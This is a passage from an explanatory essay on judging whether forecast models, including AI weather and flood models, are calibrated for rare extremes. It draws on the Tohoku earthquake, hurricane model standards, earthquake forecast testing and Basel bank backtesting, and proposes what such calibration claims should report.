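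The second method starts from the movement of the plates. Over the long run, earthquakes have to release the strain that the plates build up, minus whatever the plates release by sliding without earthquakes. Kagan and Jackson cite an estimate that strain off Tohoku builds up at 1.63 × 10²⁰ newton-metres a year. An earthquake of magnitude 8.3 releases 2.8 × 10²¹, or about 17 years' worth. If that were the largest possible earthquake, and the plates never slid without one, the trench would need one about every 17 years, or many smaller ones. The record since 1600 shows four earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, so either the plates were releasing much of the strain without earthquakes or much larger earthquakes were due.

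This method gave magnitude limits between 9.0 and 9.7 for all the main subduction zones, where one plate slides under another, with no significant differences between zones. Parameters from a 2004 study imply about five earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more worldwide per century, and five occurred in the last hundred years. Kagan and Jackson regard the closeness of the match as a coincidence.

| Estimate made before 2011 | Largest magnitude | Moment of a magnitude 9 relative to this |
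|---|---|---|
| Official maps, southern zones | Below 7.5 | More than 180 times |
| Official maps, northern zones | 8 to 8.3 | 11 to 32 times |
| Ruff and Kanamori's pattern, Tohoku | 8.2 to 8.35 | 9 to 16 times |
| Kagan's plate-movement estimates, 1997 and 2002 | 8.5 to 8.7 | 3 to 6 times |
| EQECAT's model | 8.75 | 2.4 times |
| Worldwide estimate, 2004 | 9.6 | One-eighth |

Kagan and Jackson are right that published worldwide data allowed a magnitude 9, but their case is weaker than it looks in hindsight. Kagan's earlier estimates of the maximum magnitude were below 9, with an uncertainty of about 0.3. The estimate rose from 8.6 to 9.6 mainly because the assumed size and stiffness of the fault zone changed. Doubling any one of these inputs changes the estimate by about 0.6, which is enough to determine whether a sea wall would work. Failing to find a significant difference between zones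 also doesn't prove that they are the same.

The return period of magnitude 9 earthquakes off Tohoku is also uncertain. Kagan and Jackson estimate that one strikes every 300 to 400 years. If none occurred between 869 and 2011, the chance of such a long gap would be 2% with a 300-year return period and 6% with a 400-year one. The record therefore suggests a longer interval, unless earlier earthquakes of this size produced smaller tsunamis that historians underestimated, which Kagan and Jackson consider possible. The evidence for including a magnitude 9 earthquake in a model was thus much stronger than the evidence for any particular probability.

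### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was designed in 1966 for a wave of about 3 metres (Omoto, 2016, *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*). A 2011 mission from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reported that the operator raised the expected height to 5.7 metres after 2002 without changing the plant's licensing documents. The tsunami that reached the plant was about 14 to 15 metres high. It flooded the site and knocked out the power needed to cool the reactors.

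The error in the maximum magnitude doesn't fully explain this failure. The government's earthquake headquarters published a long-term evaluation of the trench in 2002, and the operator used it for trial calculations in 2008. A press account of the IAEA's final report, reposted by ICSF, describes a calculation made between 2007 and 2009 that assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima and gave a wave of around 15 metres at the plant. A smaller earthquake off Fukushima could therefore produce a wave of almost the same height as the one in 2011.

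The operator, TEPCO, says it treated the calculation as hypothetical because the standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers didn't include tsunamis from the trench off Fukushima, and because nobody had yet settled on a model of the tsunami's source. Both reasons concern how well established the estimate was, but the decision also depended on what would happen if it were right. The loss would have been so large that even a small chance of a flooded reactor could have justified waterproofing the backup generators, which is far cheaper than building a higher sea wall.

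### What the insurers' models had assumed

The commercial models did little better than the official maps they drew on. Tabucchi and Grossi give magnitude 8.3 as the largest earthquake that RMS considered credible on that part of the trench. EQECAT allowed for magnitudes up to 8.75, above the official limit. None of the models, including AIR's, contained an earthquake like Tohoku. AIR Worldwide's *Tohoku Earthquake* (2011), issued the day after it struck, states that AIR's Japan model didn't account for tsunamis either.

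As with Andrew, modellers estimated the Tohoku loss after the event. AIR's first range was $15–35 billion in insured property losses. By April, RMS had estimated $21–34 billion, including life insurance. A year later Tabucchi and Grossi reported that the total was "tracking well". The figures for the separate types of insurance are less reassuring.

| Type of insurance | RMS estimate, April 2011 (billion yen) | Reported by April 2012 (billion yen) |
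|---|---|---|
| Homes, excluding the government's share | 330–460 | 670 |
| Co-operatives | 540–710 | 890 |
| Life | 250–670 | 201 |
| Sum of the three | 1,120–1,840 | 1,761 |

Two of the three reported losses were above their ranges and one was below, but their sum fell inside its range because the errors cancelled out, as they can in an occurrence ratio. The overall total was still uncertain because there was little public data on commercial and industrial losses.

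Some assumptions instead overstated the hazard. Before 2011, no one had detailed measurements of shaking from an earthquake in Japan as large as Tohoku, so modellers extended equations fitted to smaller ones, which made the shaking grow steeply with magnitude. Verisk's *After Tohoku* reports that the Tohoku records showed it levels off. Tabucchi and Grossi found that shaking was stronger than expected within 100 kilometres of the rupture but weaker further away. A model can therefore understate the size of the worst earthquake while overstating the shaking it would cause.

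### The dispute over hazard maps

Stein, Geller and Liu argue that Tohoku was one of a series of failures of earthquake hazard maps. The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, which killed more than 80,000 people, and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti both struck faults that the maps showed as low hazard. Shaking in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2011 was much stronger than the map predicted for a 10,000-year period. Stein and colleagues divide the causes into bad physics, bad assumptions, bad data and bad luck, and argue that there have been too many surprises for luck to explain. They want mapmakers to publish their uncertainties and test their maps against simple alternatives, such as a map with the same hazard everywhere.

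The examples Stein and colleagues use are all earthquakes that caused disasters, which creates the same problem as judging forecasts only on extremes that happened. Suppose a perfect map covers 1,000 towns, far enough apart to be independent, and gives each a 10% chance of shaking above its mapped level within 50 years. About 100 towns should have shaking above that level, or two a year, and news reports could present every one as a failure of the map. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this bias in a worldwide analysis they cite, which found that shaking in large earthquakes was often much stronger than mapped.

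Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) reply in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* that the critics confused where earthquakes occur with how strongly the ground is likely to shake. Geller had pointed out that Japan's deadly earthquakes since 1979 had struck places the map rated as relatively safe. But a hazard map gives the probability of shaking at each place, and deaths also depend on buildings, population and tsunamis. For example, RMS estimated that shaking alone would have killed only hundreds of people in the Tohoku earthquake. Hanks and colleagues saw no good reason to discard the method. The seismologist Arthur Frankel then opened a critical exchange with *Comment on "Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it"* (2013), in the journal that had published the paper by Stein and colleagues.

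Later tests gave each side some support. Innovations Report's *Babe Ruth and earthquake hazard maps* describes a study of Japan's national map, which showed the level of shaking that should be exceeded at 5% of sites over 50 years. By the most common measure, a uniform map and a map with the hazard values shuffled at random both did better than the real one. This counts against the map, but the measure checks whether the right share of sites exceeded the mapped level. A uniform map can pass without showing which places are dangerous, just as Anna's constant 1% flood forecast passes a calibration test.

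A decade-long project that included Stein then compared maps of California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France with records of past shaking. All five maps seemed to predict too much shaking, the opposite of the error at Tohoku. Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?* (2024) attributes most of the mismatch to the equations used to convert the maps' physical units to the historical records' intensity scale. Stein concluded that there was "no fundamental problem" with the maps. Geller has not taken that view in print. Mulargia, Stark and Geller had objected in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* (2016) that no one had ever validated the method by objective testing.

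The method itself didn't exclude a magnitude 9, as its defenders say. It adds up the contributions of all the earthquakes on a list, much as a catastrophe model does, and that list could have included a magnitude 9 with a return period of 1,000 years. But the critics are right that the list depended on the mapmakers' beliefs, and that ordinary testing could not have exposed the omission in time. The 2024 study doesn't settle this part of the dispute, because records of past shaking contain few or no earthquakes as large as the one omitted.

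### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Japanese maps had a false upper limit because of a short record, much like the upper limits on FourCastNet's cyclones and the Swiss river model's floods. The plate-age pattern also resembles overfitting, in which a model learns a relationship that holds in a small sample but fails outside it.

Japan's limit arose differently from a neural network's. A committee set it by interpreting historical records and theories about a particular fault, then published the numbers. Other scientists could contest them, and some did before 2011. A neural network's limit results from its training data and design, and even its developers may not know it exists until they run an experiment. They then can't correct it by changing a number in a table. However, a network doesn't depend on a theory of plate age, and it can sometimes transfer what it has learned from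 one region to another without a committee having to agree that the regions are alike. Tohoku is therefore good evidence about how experts can misjudge a maximum, but only indirect evidence about AI.

Catastrophe models are most comparable to AI models that estimate long-run frequencies, such as climate emulators and storm generators like StormGen. Both kinds of model give zero probability to any event they can't generate. A weather model that forecasts next week's hurricane has an advantage over any hazard map because it starts from the current state of the atmosphere. Its task is closer to Clark's on the morning Andrew struck, when the storm already existed and she only had to work out its consequences.

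Both disasters are famous because the estimates were too low, so they can't show how often catastrophe models are wrong, or whether they usually err high or low. The corrections could overestimate the risk. After 2011, EQECAT considered raising the largest magnitude to 9 or more on every subduction zone worldwide. AIR's 2013 model, described by Mahdyiar and Zalisk (2013), added tsunamis and allowed for a magnitude 8.6 earthquake near Tokyo on a segment that the official maps had not treated as a source. These changes are reasonable, but the rates assigned to the added earthquakes are very hard to check. At about five magnitude 9 earthquakes a century worldwide, it would take roughly 200 years to show that a model had the global rate wrong by a factor of two, and far longer for any single trench.

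## What a claim of calibration on rare events should have to show

Insurance regulators, seismologists and bank supervisors depend on models of events too rare to check quickly, and they have written rules for testing those models. None of these rules is strict enough to support a claim that an AI system is calibrated on extreme events, but AI evaluators could borrow something from each.

### Standards for hurricane models

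Florida insurers can base their hurricane prices on a simulation model only if a state commission has found that it meets all of the commission's standards. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out the current rules. The modelling company must show that the model reproduces past hurricane losses without bias, using claims from more than two insurers, and that its simulated storms agree statistically with the historical record. Outside experts visit each company and can inspect its trade secrets.

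The Commission calls the models it accepts "accurate", meaning that they meet its standards. It adds that accuracy can't mean that a model "conforms exactly to known facts". There are few known facts about the strongest storms. The Commission's reference record has three Category 5 landfalls in Florida in 125 years, so the 95% interval for the average time between them is about 14 to 200 years. A model that simulated these storms twice as often as the record shows, or half as often, would still be within that interval. North-east Florida has had no landfall above Category 2 in that time, so the yearly chance of a stronger one there could be anything up to about 2.4%.

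Companies must report losses for return periods of up to 10,000 years, describe their uncertainty, and state where their method can't give a viable answer. Even so, a 10,000-year loss is an untested result of the model's assumptions.

The Commission is strictest about changes. If a company finds that its customers are using a version whose expected losses differ from the accepted version's by more than 1% in any ZIP code, the Commission immediately suspends its acceptance of the model, and the company has 60 days to fix the problem. Companies also report changes that shouldn't affect Florida's results. For example, Moody's asked in June 2025 for approval of an update to the software platform that runs its hurricane models, according to a letter from the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025).

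The 2025 rules are the first to include a standard on AI, and the Commission will vote on models under them between May and July 2027. Companies must document how they trained any AI component and how they measured its effectiveness, but the standard doesn't require them to test it on storms stronger than those in its training data.

The US Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2021) tells actuaries who use these models to consider whether the historical data represent the full range of outcomes that are reasonable to expect given current knowledge, and to consider any known disagreements among experts. An actuary who had done both for Japan's earthquake maps before 2011 would have found the satellite evidence of a locked plate boundary and the deposits of the Jogan tsunami. But the standard sets no pass mark and leaves most decisions to professional judgement,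 so an actuary could comply with it and still rely on a model whose estimates for the rarest events no one has tested.

### Forecasts fixed before the event

Seismologists in the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) test models on earthquakes that haven't happened yet. The approach grew out of a contest in California, in which researchers used data from before 2006 to forecast how many earthquakes would occur between 2006 and 2011 in each of many small ranges of place, time and magnitude. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) explains that testing on future earthquakes nearly eliminates the concern that a model merely fits the data used to test it. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* describes how CSEP's organisers also fix the region, magnitude range, dataset and tests beforehand.

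*Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) contrasts live testing with "pseudo-prospective" testing, which imitates a live forecast using past data. Pseudo-prospective tests can be biased because modellers already know what happened, which can influence their choices even if they never train on the test period. The tests of AI ensembles on the weather records of 2022 were pseudo-prospective.

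CSEP's approach is slow. In Italy, researchers submitted eighteen forecasts for the next five or ten years to a testing centre in Zurich. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) describes a trade-off between robust results and a short experiment. The evidence also comes mostly from moderate earthquakes. By the Gutenberg-Richter law, a test with 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more would contain about one of magnitude 8.

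Some AI models can't be tested this way. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) applies CSEP's tests to neural networks by having each model simulate the next 24 hours of earthquakes 10,000 times for every day of the test period. Three of the five networks were too slow for this. The other two don't forecast magnitudes, so the tests could check only when and where they forecast earthquakes. The magnitude test could be run only on ETAS, a standard statistical model in which each earthquake can trigger others.

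### A test with a pass mark

Banks estimate how much their trading could lose in a day, and supervisors check the estimate against actual results. Under the *Internal models approach* of the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, each bank states a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors then count the days on which the bank lost more, called exceptions, over 250 trading days. An accurate model would average 2.5. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The bank needs more capital in the amber zone and still more in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid it to use the model.

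The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind these limits. Suppose the bank's losses really exceed its estimate on 2% of days, twice as often as it claims. The chance of at most four exceptions is then

Σ (k = 0 to 4) C(250, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.6% + 3.3% + 8.3% + 14.0% + 17.7% = 43.9%

so the model lands in the green zone about 44% of the time.

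| Days on which losses really exceed the estimate | Green zone | Amber zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as claimed) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee uses three zones because, as it acknowledges, no single limit would catch bad models without also failing too many good ones. The test is weak because a year provides only about 250 forecasts, and reliably telling 2% from 1% takes about 1,000 independent ones. For rarer losses, the test would be almost useless. A bank that correctly claimed a 0.1% chance would have no exceptions in 78% of years, and if the true chance were 0.2%, it would still have none in 61%.

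The test also counts exceptions without measuring their size, so a loss 1% above the estimate counts the same as one ten times as large. The calculation treats days as independent, although market crises can produce several exceptions in a week.

Basel's most useful idea for AI forecasting is to set the consequences of each test result in advance. An ambiguous result already raises the bank's capital requirement, so the supervisor doesn't have to prove the model wrong first. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its result by losing records.

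### What a claim should state

A developer who claims that an AI system is calibrated on rare events should report nine things. Each would have prevented or exposed an error described in earlier sections.

1. The event and its threshold, fixed before anyone sees the results. "Extreme rain" is too vague. The claim should give the level, the places, the forecast length and the rule for deciding which forecasts count. If evaluators choose cases because they turned out extreme, even a perfect forecast looks too low.

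2. The dataset that counts as the truth. GraphCast beat ECMWF's physics-based model on the heat records of 2020 when researchers used one dataset and lost when they used the other. Messori and colleagues recommend checking against a source independent of all the models, such as weather stations, and starting every model from the same data.

3. The number of independent events and how the developer counted them. The test of ECMWF's cyclone correction covered 70 storms, but all its Category 5 data came from two of them.

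4. A proper score for the tail, the occurrence ratio and a test of tail calibration, each with an interval that allows for events that happen together. One number isn't enough. Carla's flood forecasts had an occurrence ratio of almost 1 although her probabilities for the dangerous days were ten times too low, and the rain forecasts with the better average score had the worse tail.

5. How far the events lie beyond the training data. A record for one town may be an ordinary value for a global model, so the claim should separate events inside the range of the training data from those outside it. A third group for events with no close counterpart anywhere would be better still.

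6. Results from a version trained without the extremes. FourCastNet's usual scores barely changed when it had never seen a strong cyclone, yet it gave Hurricane Lee no chance of reaching Category 5. Only the removal test exposed this.

7. A comparison with historical frequencies and with a physics-based or statistical model. The developer should correct the rival's simple biases first. An ordinary bell-curve correction improved ECMWF's ensemble on heat records by more than half of WeatherNext 2's original lead.

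8. The rarest level that the evidence reaches. Japan's hazard map implied return periods of tens of thousands of years for shaking that came within two years. A reader should be able to see where the tested range ends and assumption takes over.

9. What happens when the model changes. A new version has no live record, and corrections fitted to the old version's errors may not suit it. The developer should rerun the same tests on past events before switching, publish how the probabilities of extremes have changed, and give each result a version number.

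Who runs the test also matters. Messori and colleagues note that the few published studies of AI ensembles are promising but often come from the models' developers. CSEP avoids this problem by having modellers hand their forecasts to a testing centre.

### "Calibrated for 100-year floods"

Suppose a company says its AI model is "calibrated for 100-year floods". This could mean that the model's daily forecasts give the right probability of a flood that size, or that the river levels it labels "100-year" have a 1% chance of being exceeded each year. Suppose the company means the second, and checked the levels at 500 gauges over the 43 years from 1979 to 2021. With 21,500 gauge-years of data, it should expect 215 exceedances. It finds 225, slightly more than forecast, so the occurrence ratio, forecast divided by observed, is 215/225, or 0.96. If the exceedances were independent, this count would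 be enough to estimate the true rate to within about 13%.

But a single storm can flood a whole region. If each flood passes the 100-year level at 25 gauges at once, the company has seen only nine independent floods, against an expected 8.6. The 95% interval for a count of nine runs from about 4 to 17, which puts the true yearly chance at a gauge between 0.5% and 2%. The company's 100-year level could therefore be a 50-year level or a 200-year level. Even if its levels were exactly right, it could easily have seen from 3 to 15 floods, or 75 to 375 exceedances.

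Counting floods isn't enough when they differ in size. Suppose the 225 exceedances came from two floods that each struck 60 gauges and 105 local ones that each struck a single gauge. That makes 107 floods, but two of them account for more than half the total. The number of equal-sized floods that would carry the same information is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared sizes:

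225² / (2 × 60² + 105 × 1²) ≈ 7

The result means even less if the company fitted its levels to the same 43 years, because a fitted curve tends to match its own data whether or not it predicts the future well. If the company used the first 30 years for fitting and the other 13 for testing, it would expect only 2.6 floods in the test period. A better method is to leave out each river basin in turn, train the model on the rest and test it on the missing one. Then all 43 years can be used for testing, as long as the basin left out doesn't share floods with those used in training.

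A warming climate adds another difficulty. If the chance of passing the level was 0.5% a year in the first half of the record and 1.5% in the second, it averaged 1%. The company would look calibrated, but the level would be too low for a bridge built today.

Nine floods are also too few to test the model's predictions of flood size well. If seven of the nine were larger than the model's median for floods above the threshold, the model might be underestimating the worst floods, but even if the median were correct, seven or more would exceed it 9% of the time.

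The 21,500 years of data are worth about 860 independent years, so the company should expect about 8.6 floods at the 100-year level. That is just short of the 10 or so expected floods needed to detect a twofold error. Detecting a 50% error at that level would take about 35 expected floods, or 175 years of records from the same gauges. At the 500-year level, the company should expect only 1.7 floods, and at the 1,000-year level there is a 42% chance of seeing none.

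If the company had tested its model by leaving out basins, it could fairly say something like this:

> From 1979 to 2021, rivers passed our estimated 100-year level 225 times at 500 gauges, compared with 215 expected. We count these as nine independent floods. For each basin, we used a model trained only on other basins. On average over the period, our "100-year" level had a return period of between 50 and 200 years. It may be too low for today's climate. A standard statistical fit did about as well, and nine floods are too few to show which is better. We can't yet say whether our flood sizes are right, and we have no useful evidence on rarer floods. These results apply to version 2 of the model.

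This claim is less impressive than "calibrated for 100-year floods", but an engineer could use it. It shows that the estimated flood level is roughly right and that a bridge whose failure would do great damage needs a larger margin.

### Objections

Some of these tests take a lot of computing. Sun and colleagues needed 25 training runs for FourCastNet and lacked the resources to retrain GraphCast from scratch. A developer could instead withhold extremes from a small version of the same design, although the full-sized model might behave differently. But withholding extremes is the only test on the list that always requires new training. Most of the others need only careful counting and reporting, and rerunning a model on past events takes much less computing for an AI system than for a physics-based one.

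Under this list, a company can publish a 1,000-year flood level as long as it makes clear that the figure depends on an assumed tail and shows how much it changes under other plausible assumptions. The list doesn't require a tested probability because no one can test probabilities for the rarest events. If regulators accepted only tested probabilities, they would have to reject every estimate of a 1,000-year flood, including those from conventional methods, and dam builders would have nothing to use.

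Indirect evidence can also help. The earthquakes a model predicts have to release the strain that the plates build up. Withholding the strongest storms from a weather model's training data can show whether it is able to forecast storms stronger than any it was trained on. These tests can show that a probability of zero is wrong, but they can't confirm a probability of one in 1,000.

A single event can also be strong evidence against a very small probability. Suppose one model gives a flood at a particular dam a 0.01% chance each year and another gives it 1%. If the flood comes next year, the odds shift by a factor of 100 towards the second model. A year without a flood shifts them by only about 1% towards the first. This works only if someone chose the dam beforehand, because 10,000 independent dams with a 0.01% chance each would average about one flood a year.

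The strongest objection to requiring this evidence is that a poorly tested forecast may still be the best one available. Emergency managers may have to decide within days whether to evacuate, and the physics-based forecast may be no better tested on extremes. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, for example, made large errors in both directions on heat records. Requiring all nine kinds of evidence only from AI systems would favor older methods that might do worse on the same tests.

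This is a good reason to apply the same list to every forecaster, and to use the best forecast even when it falls short. However, choosing a forecaster takes less evidence than relying on its probabilities. The 2025 hurricane season gave good evidence for using DeepMind's track forecasts, but almost none about whether Category 5 landfalls happen 2% of the time when the same model gives them a 2% chance. A county could reasonably use the model's track forecast and still plan for a stronger storm than it predicts.

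Standards can also give false comfort. In Florida, "accurate" officially means that a model met the standards, but a homeowner would probably think it means the numbers are right. A certificate that an AI system is "calibrated on extremes" would mislead in the same way if it left out how many events the system was tested on and the rarest level tested.

### Hedging between forecasters

Users who can't tell which forecaster is right can combine them. The simplest way is a weighted average of their probabilities:

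p = w × a + (1 − w) × b

where a and b are the two forecasts and w is the weight on the first. Suppose an AI ensemble gives a flood no chance and a physics-based ensemble gives it 10%. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 5%. If either forecaster is right, an equal average can't understate the true probability by more than half, so one system's blind spot can't reduce the warning to zero.

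Averaging forecasts produces more false alarms. If one forecaster correctly gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 10%, the average is about 5%, or fifty times too high. That is acceptable for a hospital deciding whether to move its generators upstairs, because the precaution costs little compared with the possible loss, but much less acceptable for a city deciding whether to evacuate.

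Weighting forecasters by their past record can remove the hedge against a rare event, because ordinary days dominate the record. A standard method multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. Over a long record, the combined forecast's logarithmic score is then almost as good as that of the best forecaster. But suppose an AI system and a physics-based system start with equal weight, and the AI system gives the actual outcome a probability 1% higher, in relative terms, on each of 1,000 ordinary days. Since 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 21,000, the physics-based system's weight falls to about one in 21,000. If it then gives a flood a 10% chance and the AI system gives none, the combined forecast is about 0.0005%. Keeping at least 10% of the weight on each system would raise the forecast to 1%.

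Combining forecasters is a useful hedge only if they make different mistakes. The five copies of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones all made the same error on Hurricane Lee, so averaging them would not have helped. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were all trained on ERA5 and may share its weaknesses. Pairing an AI model with a physics-based one, or with a curve fitted to local station records, is safer. On world events, two language models given the same market price provide nearly the same protection as one.

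The evidence for combining weather models is encouraging. Messori and colleagues describe a study of strong low-level winds over the South China Sea in which Pangu-Weather's forecasts were too weak and ECMWF's too strong, so combining the two could offset their errors. For Typhoon Bebinca, a combination of physics-based and AI forecasts, weighted in real time, predicted the track better than the physics-based forecast did and the strength about as well. Messori and colleagues caution that such combinations can still lose skill in extreme or unusual conditions.

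Users shouldn't simply follow whichever forecaster gives the highest probability, because they would then act on every false alarm from a forecaster that predicts a flood each morning. Before adding a forecaster to those they consult, they should check that it is reasonably calibrated on common events, for which there is plenty of data.

Disagreement between forecasters often doesn't change the decision. The chemical plant in the earlier example should take its precaution at any probability above 0.02%, so it should act whether a forecaster says 0.1% or 1%. When forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the user can look for a cheaper or reversible precaution. A town that can't tell whether its 100-year flood level is 3.5 or 4.5 metres could build a wall for the lower level on foundations strong enough for the higher one, then add the extra metre if it looks necessary after the next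 decade's floods.
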